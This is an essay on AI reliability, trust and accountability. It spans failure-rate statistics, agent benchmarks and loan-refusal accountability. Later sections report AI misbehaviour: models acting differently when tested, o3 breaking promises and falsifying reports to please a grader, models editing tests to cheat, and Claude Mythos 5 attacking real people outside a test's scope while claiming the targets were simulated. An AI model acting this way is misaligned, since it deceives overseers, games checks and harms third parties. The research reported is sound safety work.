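Ryan wants people to call AI reliable instead of trustworthy, and Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi asked for reliable AI in cybersecurity. Under this proposal, buyers and regulators would ask how dependably a system does a given task under given conditions, instead of whether people can trust it. A hospital can ask this about a diagnostic program as easily as about a thermometer, without deciding whether either has goodwill.

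### Believing a process that nobody can follow

Nobody can check every step by which a large AI system reaches its output, so it is not obvious why anyone should believe the result. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque when its steps can't all be checked. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) takes up the same problem for computer simulations. If justified belief required checking the steps, scientists would not be justified in believing most of their simulation results.

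Durán and Formanek avoid this conclusion by adapting process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's example is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine was luck. In their version, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable computer simulation produced it. The evidence of reliability comes from outside the computation, and they list four sources:

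- **Verification and validation.** Verification checks that the program solves its mathematical model correctly. Validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers build different models of the same thing and see where they agree. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely about when it would peak, although one put the share of people affected 5% to 10% higher.
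- **A history of successes and failures** with the techniques used to build the simulation.
- **Expert knowledge**, which they consider weak evidence by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Goldman's theory doesn't require believers to have reasons for thinking the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek do require this, which makes their version more useful as a public standard, since a regulator can ask for the reasons. But those reasons depend on further methods that also need support, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of support ends. In practice it probably ends with people whose competence others take on trust.

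Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and argues that a good score isn't enough. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 ID photos to distinguish people convicted of or wanted for crimes from everyone else. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Durán says this score doesn't justify believing anyone is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that the network had no data on. He therefore also asks whether a system fits established knowledge in its field and whether its results have survived scrutiny by scientists and the public.

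This gives the right result for the face classifier, but it makes reliability harder to measure, because two regulators could agree about every error a system had made and still disagree about whether it was reliable. In *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, Alvarado (2024) raises a different worry, that an artefact's reliability depends on its internal features, which a theory based on external evidence may neglect.

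### Is it enough to communicate reliability?

In 2024 the philosophers Dorsch and Deroy argued that morally trustworthy AI is unnecessary. They think trusting someone means expecting them to do the right thing for the right reasons. Today's AI can't do this, in their view, but they mainly argue that it would not help much even if it could.

Dorsch and Deroy's example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives reports of child mistreatment a score of up to 20. The score predicts how likely child welfare services are to become involved with the family in the long term. Above a threshold, staff must investigate. Otherwise a screener decides whether to investigate, and has to judge when the score is wrong. Replacing the software with a morally perfect agent would not make this easier, because good intentions don't reveal which facts predict harm to a child. The screener would learn more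 if each score came with a confidence level. A score of 18 with 80% confidence calls for a different response from a score of 18 with 20% confidence. Dorsch and Deroy would also add an explanation, for example that the confidence would fall sharply without a parent's recent drug charges.

They do think trust is useful between people. Someone might let their partner cut their hair for the first time because the partner is careful and kind, relying on good character in place of a record of good haircuts. Software tested on many cases with known answers already has a record, so people don't need a substitute.

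This argument is convincing about motives, since the screener's problem isn't a lack of goodwill, but it is less convincing about the numbers. Dorsch and Deroy count the F1 score as a measure of a system's confidence. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that were correctly flagged with the share of cases needing a flag that got one. Testers calculate it over a whole set of cases, so it is the same for every call and the screener can't use it to decide which score to doubt. Some algorithms give a probability for each case, which can help if the probabilities match how often the system is right.

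People also have to use reliability figures well. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies of people working with AI. The teams often did better than people working alone, but on average they did not do better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Showing users explanations or confidence scores did not reliably change this. Dorsch and Deroy may still be right that moral trust would add nothing, even if communicating reliability is not enough to produce good decisions.

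### What a reliability claim has to specify

The claim "This system is 99% reliable" means little by itself. Suppose a national health service buys a program that picks out urgent letters from family doctors. A usable claim about the program's reliability would have four parts.

| Part of the claim | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Mark letters that need a reply within 24 hours | Managers use the program to decide who gets treatment |
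| Conditions | Typed letters in English, current version of the software | A clinic feeds it scanned handwriting |
| Failure criterion | Missing an urgent letter, with false alarms counted separately | One figure mixes dangerous errors with harmless ones |
| Sample | 300 letters drawn at random from last month's post | The seller tests it on easy letters |

IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, shows how a system's reliability can depend on where it is used. Durán describes it as successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' best diagnosis. The doctors may sometimes have been wrong, but hospitals there could not rely on the American results as evidence that the program would work for them.

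The failure criterion can be harder to choose than it looks. The Allegheny tool predicts whether child welfare services will become involved with a family, not whether a child will come to harm. If the services have watched some families more closely than others, the tool could predict involvement well but harm badly. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that most failures of AI agents are benign while a few are catastrophic, and that agents' rankings vary with the choice of tasks, their difficulty and who or what judges the results. A sample can also mislead if a system behaves differently when people test it.

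### 300 trials without a failure

Suppose the program sorts all 300 test letters correctly. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a program completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 trials, the bound is just under 1%. If the health service uses the program on 10,000 letters a day, the perfect test result is compatible with about 100 failures a day.

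| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate left open | Failures a day at 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true number may be far lower, even zero. The 95% means that if the failure rate were above the limit, fewer than one 300-trial test in 20 would show no failures. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%, or 157 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers had taken 30 letters and reworded each one ten times, they might have learned little more than from 30 trials.

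Trials alone cannot practically show that a system has a very low failure rate. The US Federal Aviation Administration has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by trial would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft. Aircraft engineers therefore also need evidence about the design and its parts, which is harder to get for a neural network whose workings nobody can follow.

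### Testing AI agents

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They gave the models 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 airline customer service tasks, and ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made the models' software tools fail at random.

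Their measures separate reliability from accuracy. To measure consistency, they score each task (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which an agent completes the task. A task that the agent always completes or always fails scores 1, and one it completes half the time scores 0. Suppose two agents both succeed in 80% of their runs. Agent A always succeeds at eight tasks out of ten and always fails at the other two, so its consistency is 1. Agent B succeeds in four runs out of five on every task, so its consistency is 0.36. A user can learn which two tasks not to give A, but B might fail at any of them.

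Reliability improved much less than accuracy over the 24 months, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any on the general tasks. Most models coped well when tools failed, but many still gave different results when the instructions were reworded. Recent models were better at estimating how often they would be right overall, but on the general tasks they had not become better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, which is what Dorsch and Deroy's screener needs.

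The study covers a narrow range of tasks and no models released since mid-2026. Its customer service sample is also small, with only 26 tasks. By the formula above, a model that completed all 26 in every run could still fail on up to 11% of new tasks of the same kind, because repeated runs don't add new tasks to the sample.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score, so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare disasters. Their separate safety score multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how serious the violations are, counting a minor violation a quarter as much as a severe one. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%, though a bank might reasonably accept only the second.

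### When conditions change after the test

A test shows how well a program performed in the past. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, describes several ways a diagnostic program can get worse even if nobody changes it. The hospital may change the software that stores patients' records, wealthier people may move into the area, or a celebrity's illness may prompt many more people to get checked for it.

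One response is to monitor the system and update it when its performance drops, but an update can also change the system's answers in ways that users don't expect. Hatherley describes a doctor who enters the same symptoms and history before and after an update and gets two different diagnoses. The newer one isn't necessarily better. Doctors who had learned when to overrule the old version have to learn again, and in experiments, teams of people and AI have performed worse in the meantime.

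Strictly speaking, each update also restarts the count, since the 300 clean trials were run on the old version. A developer that updates a system every week may never collect a long record for any version. The standard can still work if developers rerun a large test before each release, but it then requires ongoing testing rather than a one-off certificate.

### Strange errors

In *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) object to judging systems by how often they are wrong. They imagine an oncologist and a program that disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the program in 990. If only the error rate matters, the patient has better reason to believe the program.

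Rathkopf and Heinrichs answer with an example from Humphreys. Roger nearly always identifies pictures of cubes correctly, but occasionally he calls a cube a hippopotamus. After one such answer, people would doubt whether he had ever known what a cube was. Image classifiers make similar mistakes. In a famous case, a barely visible alteration to a picture of a panda led one to label it a gibbon, with 99% probability. Rathkopf and Heinrichs call an error strange if it results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and if the error would strike people who knew the right answer as radically wrong. Some ordinary photographs also produce such errors, without any deliberate alteration. An obscure pattern in a scan might lead a program to diagnose a brain tumour as meningitis.

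Defenders of reliability can reply by weighting errors by the harm they do. The program makes 10 errors per 1,000 cases and the oncologist makes 50, so the program does more harm only if its errors are, on average, more than five times as harmful. Strange errors need not be worse than familiar ones, since a mistake that is easy to understand, such as calling a tumour harmless, can kill. The 3/n limit also applies to strange errors, because testers don't have to predict what a failure will look like, only recognise it when it happens. The reply is weaker for errors that are both very rare and very harmful, because a test of practical size may not include any.

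Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider allowing only models whose answers never stray more than a set distance from the truth. They argue that no finite test can show that a model will never exceed the limit, and that the rule might exclude an accurate model in favour of a less accurate one with more familiar errors. In their example, choosing an oncologist over a program would mean 40 more errors per 1,000 cases.

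*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) offers another explanation of what is wrong with Roger. It argues that reliable models can fail to give people knowledge, and compares this to cases where a well-supported belief is true only by luck, as when someone reads the right time from a stopped clock. A patient who gets the right treatment may not care about the difference, but it becomes important when conditions change, because a model that was right by accident is more likely to go wrong.

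### Reliable for whom?

As with the skin cancer software, a good average can hide bad results for a minority. Suppose a diagnostic program is right for 98% of patients in a group that makes up 95% of the population, and for 78% of everyone else. Overall, it is right 97% of the time. A random test of 300 patients would include about 15 from the smaller group, and even if the program got all 15 right, its failure rate for that group could still be as high as 18%. Hatherley points out that whether a doctor or a program is more reliable can also depend on whether they are compared across the whole population, the local community or a particular group of patients, and that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison.

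Testing each group separately would solve much of this problem. The failure criterion can also include harm to people who don't use the system. Ferrario and colleagues extend computational reliabilism to ask when patients and other third parties are justified in accepting a result.

However, somebody has to decide which harms count, and no measurement of reliability can settle that. Metzinger's objection to robust AI, that it can make an unethical owner more effective, also applies to reliable AI. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes evidence that a model is reliable from a moral justification for using it. Reliability is close to a precondition for that justification, since an unreliable model's decisions are unlikely to be fair. Developers and authorities are responsible for showing that a model is reliable. According to *Why Reliabilism Is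 Not Enough*, people generally adopt reliabilism about machine learning without realising it, which may make the moral question easy to overlook.

### Models with no single task

A claim that a system is reliable has to specify a task, but a general-purpose language model has no single task. The best solution is to test the model for each use rather than as a whole. A health service that wants a chatbot to sort letters can test how well it sorts them, and the chatbot's score in law exams is irrelevant.

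This works for organisations with a fixed use in mind. It works less well for someone who asks a chatbot about a rash, a tenancy agreement and a quarrel with their sister. The question about the quarrel may have no right answer. Testing 1,000 tasks 300 times each would take 300,000 trials, and even a perfect result would not rule out a failure rate of almost 1% on each task.

Dorsch and Deroy limit their argument to models trained on data with known right answers, and consider it bad engineering to use AI on tasks it was not trained for. But they also hold that trust between people is most useful when a task is new, and people routinely give general-purpose models new tasks. A model has no track record on a new task, and if it has no moral character to make up for that, its users have to check its work, avoid using it where mistakes would be serious, or depend on the developer's judgement.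 Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

### Is this standard already in the EU guidelines?

The guidelines' robustness requirement already makes reliability part of trustworthy AI. It applies throughout a system's life cycle, so it covers changes after deployment that a single test would miss.

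The summary that Floridi reproduces gives no failure rate, sample size or level of confidence. Guidelines for every kind of AI could hardly set the same failure rate for postcode readers and reactor controls. But they could require every developer to state the task, the conditions, the sample and what counts as failure, which would give buyers something to check.

Replacing the guidelines with a reliability standard would lose more than it gained. The health service's program could sort every letter correctly while its owner sold the patients' data, and the sale would breach the privacy requirement but not the robustness requirement. A broad enough definition of failure could cover privacy and discrimination, but it could not replace the accountability requirement, because someone still has to choose the definition, pay for the tests and answer to patients when urgent letters go missing.

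## Whether AI agents make motive matter again

Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, which has less room than an AI agent to do anything except its task. Someone who asks an assistant to organise a birthday party may let it choose the venue, write to the guests and pay the deposit from their bank account. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, call this agency, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions towards a user's goal without instructions for each one. They don't assume that the assistant has intentions.

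Companies train AI agents on written statements of values, and some models behave differently when they seem to be under test. Nobody needs to ask why a thermometer reads correctly, because it gives the same reading whether or not someone is calibrating it. But if an agent's good behavior might depend on someone checking, people have a practical reason to ask why it behaves well. That sounds like a question about motive, which critics of "trustworthy AI" say software doesn't have.

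### Competence and alignment

Manzini and colleagues hold that trust in an assistant is justified by the assistant's competence and its alignment with the user's values and interests. They apply both tests to the developer as well. The examples of failed alignment in the table are theirs.

| What the user counts on | Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's competence | It can do what it is supposed to do | It books the party for the wrong day |
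| Assistant's alignment | It fits the user's values and interests | A medical assistant trained on a forum of non-experts gives convincing but unsafe advice |
| Developer's competence | The developer can build a capable and aligned assistant | Nobody on the team knows enough medicine to notice the unsafe advice |
| Developer's alignment | The developer has the motives and commitments to build an aligned assistant | The company designs a travel assistant to favour hotels that have paid for access |

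The travel assistant is the most useful example because it might be excellent at booking hotels, so a test of whether the bookings went through would not reveal the problem. The medical example is less clear, since a patient could reasonably call unsafe advice incompetent. Competence and alignment are easiest to distinguish when a system can do what the user wants but does something else.

Manzini and colleagues include motives and commitments only in the conditions that apply to the developer. They concede that trust based on an AI system's inner states may be a category error, and that such a system cannot truly betray anyone. They therefore keep something like the motive condition but apply it to people, a position Ryan could largely accept.

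Manzini and colleagues want to speak of trusting the AI assistant itself, because it is opaque, complex and partly autonomous, and trust always involves uncertainty. This argument is weak, because sailors are uncertain about the weather but don't trust it in the sense that interests philosophers. Manzini and colleagues also say that AI systems often lack the law-like regularity that reliance requires. But a system can fail unpredictably in individual cases and still have a failure rate that people can measure and plan around.

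The paper calls for evidence about the assistant's design, the developer's practices and oversight by outsiders, to show users when their trust is justified. It acknowledges that good evidence reduces the need for trust. It borrows the phrase "assured reliance" for confidence that rests on norms and checks instead of beliefs about someone's motives. All six authors worked for Google, which develops such assistants, and the paper gives developers' competing commercial aims as one reason for outside oversight. It leaves open whose values an assistant should fit when a user's values would harm other people.

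### Virtue without an inner life

Three of the same researchers helped write *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which concerns AI that finds, judges and spreads information. As the paper uses the term, an "epistemic agent" pursues goals, such as answering a question, without sustained human input, and its actions change what people can find out. An AI that writes news reports or reorganises an archive could qualify. Marchal and colleagues don't require an epistemic agent to have justified beliefs.

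They set three conditions for trusting such an agent:

- **Demonstrable competence.** It can weigh evidence and separate established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. It also keeps its knowledge consistent as the world changes. An agent that learns of a new pope, for example, should update what it says about the Catholic Church's views.
- **Falsifiability.** It gives its reasons in a form that others can check, including what would make its conclusion wrong.
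- **Epistemically virtuous behaviour.** It is truthful, acknowledges the limits of its knowledge and revises its conclusions when the evidence changes.

The agent should also serve people's long-term interest in understanding things, which may mean helping a student think through an essay instead of writing it for them. Marchal and colleagues add that an agent's trustworthiness depends partly on the institutions around it, much as peer review helps make scientists credible.

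Virtue usually implies something about character, but Marchal and colleagues hold that agents which reliably behave this way do the same job as virtuous people "regardless of their internal states". Elsewhere they complain that current agents aren't truth-seeking, because they pursue accuracy largely as a means to something else, such as satisfying a reward signal. This seems to be a complaint about motive, but it is best read as a prediction about behaviour in other conditions, which makes it consistent with their view. An agent that checks its facts only because checking earns a reward may stop when the reward does.

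The falsifiability condition has a similar problem, because an agent can give reasons that had nothing to do with its decision. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that models' written reasoning is often a plausible story about an answer they would have given anyway. Lumbroso (2026) suggests a test in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*. Suppose a coding agent keeps the newer of two versions of a file and explains that the older one refers to something the team has removed. If that is the real reason, the agent should choose differently when the older version has no such reference. Lumbroso would score a record of reasons by whether another reader can use it to predict what the agent does after a change like this, without any claim about the agent's inner state.

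### Measuring what a model acts for

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to AI training. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what the developer intends, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader seems to reward, which the researchers call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

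Potter's law-fearing employer poses the same difficulty, because he acts like a decent employer as long as the law is in force. Telling the two apart would require changing what he believes about the law and watching what he does. This is hard to do with an employer, but researchers can make two copies of a model and give them opposite beliefs. A "belief" here need only be stored information that affects what the model does.

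Højmark and colleagues, who worked at Apollo Research and OpenAI, did this with thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. In one version, the grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The second version swaps their preferences. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each version, gave both copies the same tasks and compared the results. If R is how often a copy uses style f, the measure is:

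R(grader prefers f, leadership prefers the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, leadership prefers f)

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither choice was better. Other versions pitted the grader against users of AI coding tools or a fictional EU law.

The experiment needs two authorities whose preferences conflict, because when the researchers changed only one authority's preference in early trials, models applied it to the others. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style and reasoned that the leadership must want to comply. The researchers also trained the beliefs into the model because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. In one of their examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did what it thought the testers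 wanted.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. The method mostly identified the right target, but it did poorly with the version meant to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to how that version was trained, not to the method.

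They then tested four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on the model grew as training went on, while the way the model handled conflicts between the other authorities changed much less. A further experiment on the earliest and latest stages used documents in which honesty conflicted with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish only by using it.

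| Stage of training | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Swapping the model's beliefs about the grader multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage and about 68 at the late one. The late model could evidently keep its promise, since it did so 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so its broken promises were a failure of alignment rather than competence. Before it saw any documents, it had broken its promise about as often as it did under the other belief. The main effect of the experiment was therefore to make the late model honest by persuading it that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model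 could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research, a safety organisation, trained them on coding problems. On one measure of coding style, the first model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The second shifted by 15 points, compared with 2.

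The o3 models came from a single run without safety training, so these results don't show how the public version of o3 would behave. Most of the tasks were short coding exercises, and training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways. The method also can't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. But it is harder to attribute the grader's growing influence across stages to the documents, because every stage received the same ones.

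A model that pleased its users to avoid being modified would come fairly close to being trustworthy on Hardin's account, which accepts a self-interested motive. But Højmark and colleagues worry about this kind of model, since it would have no reason to keep pleasing anyone who could no longer modify it.

### When stated judgment and conduct diverge

Asking a model what it would do is easier but not enough, as an incident in July 2026 shows. During a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a model called Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by the model's developer, Anthropic, reports that the model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. The institute reports that no real-world harm resulted.

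The institute's researchers later recreated the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, report that the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. They found similar results in models from other companies, but the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

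In a person, this would suggest hypocrisy or weakness of will. In a model, answers to direct questions and conduct during a long task may simply be less connected than they are in a person. Either way, a model that can say what is right may still not do it, so its stated judgment is poor evidence of its conduct. It is also hard to tell whether its claims to think the targets were simulated reflect a factual mistake or an excuse for continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

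Good behaviour in a test is just as hard to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute tested them, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Only better training would give us reason to expect the same restraint in ordinary use.

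Testers can try to make a test look like real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. The models could not reliably tell the setting from real use, and the researchers found no confirmed sabotage. This is better evidence than good behavior in an obvious test, though it covers only one kind of work.

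### Confidence that rests on weakness

Developers also have to judge whether their models might cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that they are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has found, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from many other kinds of misalignment. It lists as a limitation the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

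METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

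Suppose the women in Potter's example felt safe because their employer had no power to dismiss them or cut their pay. They would have good grounds for confidence, but those grounds would not depend on his character, and they could disappear if a promotion gave him that power. Similarly, confidence in a model that is too weak to do serious damage can be reasonable, but it gives no reason to trust the next, more capable model.

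### Motive, or reliability in more conditions?

On one reading of this research, something like the motive condition now has an engineering meaning. Engineers can ask whether a model's good conduct depends on what the developer intends or on what the grader rewards, and the answer affects what the model will do when nobody is grading it. Repeating ordinary tests can't replace this question, because the statistical limits on a failure rate assume that the trials resemble the conditions of use. If a model behaves well only when it appears to be under test, 300 or even 30,000 trials without a failure are little evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

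This reading also weakens the strictest form of the category-mistake charge, the charge that talk of what a model acts for is as absurd as "Saturday is in bed". The o3 experiments show that two stages of the same model can differ in how far the grader's preferences govern their behaviour. The claim that a model acts for the grader's approval can therefore be true or false, which would be impossible if it were absurd in that way.

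On the other reading, all of this still counts as reliability. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) defines alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", including whether it respects the limits it has been given. A buyer could state this as an ordinary reliability claim by adding conditions, for example that the model keeps its promises even when it believes that nobody is grading it or that the grader would reward a lie. Højmark's measure compares behaviour under two conditions. It could show that a model doesn't act for the grader, but not that it acts out of goodwill.

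The second reading is right about what the experiments measure. They don't refute Ryan's argument about goodwill, because they don't show that a model consciously cares about anyone. But the first reading is a better guide to what to test, because someone who thinks only about error rates on a list of tasks might never try changing what a model believes about its grader. This method could fail with a more capable model, which might notice that someone had planted the belief and hide what it would otherwise do.

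The remaining possibility is that a model could act from a commitment, as normative accounts of trust require. OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, is one place to look for such a commitment. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI is also exploring ways to teach models why these principles matter, which is closer to what Ryan's normative account requires than training on rules alone.

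Højmark and colleagues mention the Model Spec as an authority they did not test, and one that might influence models more than the grader does. Their method could in principle compare the two. If a model followed the Model Spec even when the grader rewarded something else, that would be good evidence that the Spec's values govern its conduct. It would not show that the model had made a commitment. People usually acquire commitments by making a promise or taking on a role, and others can then hold them to it. The late o3 model did say the words of a promise, but it broke the promise in most runs when it believed the grader would reward the result. If an assistant did the same to a customer, the customer could demand an explanation or compensation only from the company behind it.

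## Accountability as the standard, and what the law requires

The company behind an AI assistant can pay compensation for harm the assistant caused, and it has a reason to change the product to avoid paying again. People who propose accountability as the standard for AI think policy should start by holding that company accountable. The EU guidelines list accountability last of their seven requirements, but on this view the other six achieve little without it.

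### Bryson's argument

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018) argued in an article for the United Nations University that no one should trust AI. For Bryson, trust is a relationship between peers in which one party can't be certain what the other will do but believes any promises they make. AI is a set of techniques for developing software, so its only peers would be other such techniques. Since those don't trust anything, she concluded that nobody can trust AI.

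By itself this doesn't prove much, because a defender of trust in AI can reject the definition. A toddler trusts a parent, for example, though they are hardly peers. Bryson's argument about punishment is better. In the slides for the talk *Artificial Intelligence and Human Cooperation*, Bryson describes moral agents as rough peers who enforce responsibilities on each other. Evolution has made people hate isolation and loss of status, so the threat of either can change what they do. Bryson adds in *Two minute statement on just AI* (2021) that penalties don't work on artefacts, because someone can easily design an artefact to ignore them.

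According to the philosopher Theodore Lechterman's *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021), Floridi and Sanders think AI can be accountable without being responsible, because people can sanction it by modifying or deleting it. Deleting a faulty program stops it from repeating the harm, but the prospect of deletion doesn't deter the next program. The o3 models that Højmark and colleagues studied did adjust their behaviour to what they believed a grader rewarded, which is a little like responding to a penalty. But OpenAI controlled the training, so an outsider who wanted to influence the models this way would have to pressure OpenAI.

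Bryson also warns, in the blog post *No one should trust AI* (2018), that robots are "the ultimate shell company". A shell company has no real business, and its owners can use it to avoid debts or taxes. If courts held a lending program responsible for its decisions, a bank could automate its lending and leave customers to claim against a program that has no assets and can't be deterred by penalties. This is a more specific version of the worry that talk of trust shifts responsibility, although here the danger comes from a change in the law.

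Bryson applies similar reasoning to organisations. Trust between people means overlooking some of what others do, which gives them privacy and room for mistakes. Bryson argues that governments and corporations shouldn't get the same leeway, so citizens should demand transparency from them and accountability from the individuals inside them. This view of trust is close to Taddeo's idea of trust as delegation without supervision, but Bryson wants people to keep supervising organisations that have power over them.

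In *Posts in 2018*, Bryson argues that if people built AI for accountability, they would know for certain who was at fault and wouldn't need trust. That goes too far, because a passenger deciding whether to get into a driverless taxi wants to know if it will crash, and knowing who would be at fault doesn't tell them that. Knowing who would be at fault helps the passenger only if the company is more careful because it expects to be held accountable.

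### A wrongly refused loan

Lechterman describes accountability as a relation in which one party answers to another for some state of affairs, according to some standard, and may face a sanction if the answer falls short.

Suppose Amina asks a bank for €10,000 to buy a van for work. The bank uses a scoring program bought from a software company, and the program relies on records from a credit agency. The agency has confused Amina with another person with the same name who stopped repaying debts. The program gives her a low score, and the bank refuses the loan.

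| Part of accountability | In Amina's case | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The bank, the software company and the credit agency | Each blames one of the others |
| To whom | Amina, the regulator and the bank's shareholders | The bank answers only to its shareholders |
| For what | Refusing a loan because of someone else's debts | The bank reports unpaid loans, and nobody counts wrong refusals |
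| By what standard | Accurate records, and the law on lending and discrimination | People disagree about what is fair |
| With what sanction | A corrected record and a new decision, compensation, or a fine | The fine costs less than fixing the problem |

Wrong refusals are easy to miss. The bank learns about bad loans when borrowers stop paying, but it never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Its figures could look excellent even if it had wrongly refused hundreds of people like Amina.

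Philosophers call the difficulty of dividing blame among so many contributors the problem of "many hands". Lechterman thinks better record-keeping would sometimes solve it, but that some contributions are too tangled for anyone to separate. In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum held that people can be accountable for harm they aren't to blame for, such as harm done by a pet or a subordinate. A law could therefore avoid the problem by making the bank answer to Amina, whoever caused the mistake, and leaving the bank to recover its losses from the credit agency.

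Whom Amina's bank answers to matters just as much. Lechterman cites research on the World Bank, which answers well to the governments that authorise it but badly to the people its decisions affect. In the philosopher Jeremy Waldron's terms, the World Bank has agent accountability, which is owed to whoever delegated the power, but lacks forensic accountability, which holds people to general moral and legal standards for what they do to anyone. Amina's bank could have the same fault if its managers explain every figure to the shareholders but Amina can't reach anyone by phone.

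Now suppose the record is right, but the program marks down people who have recently moved to the country. Lechterman describes a similar case, a credit-rating algorithm whose designers want to widen access to credit. It succeeds, and fewer borrowers default, but it still treats certain people unfairly. Someone who judges it by intentions or results may approve of it even if someone who looks at how it treats each applicant does not. Accountability can't resolve that disagreement because, in Lechterman's view, it is mainly a way to check whether people follow principles that are already settled. He points out that officials who faithfully carry out the orders of a genocidal regime are accountable in many respects.

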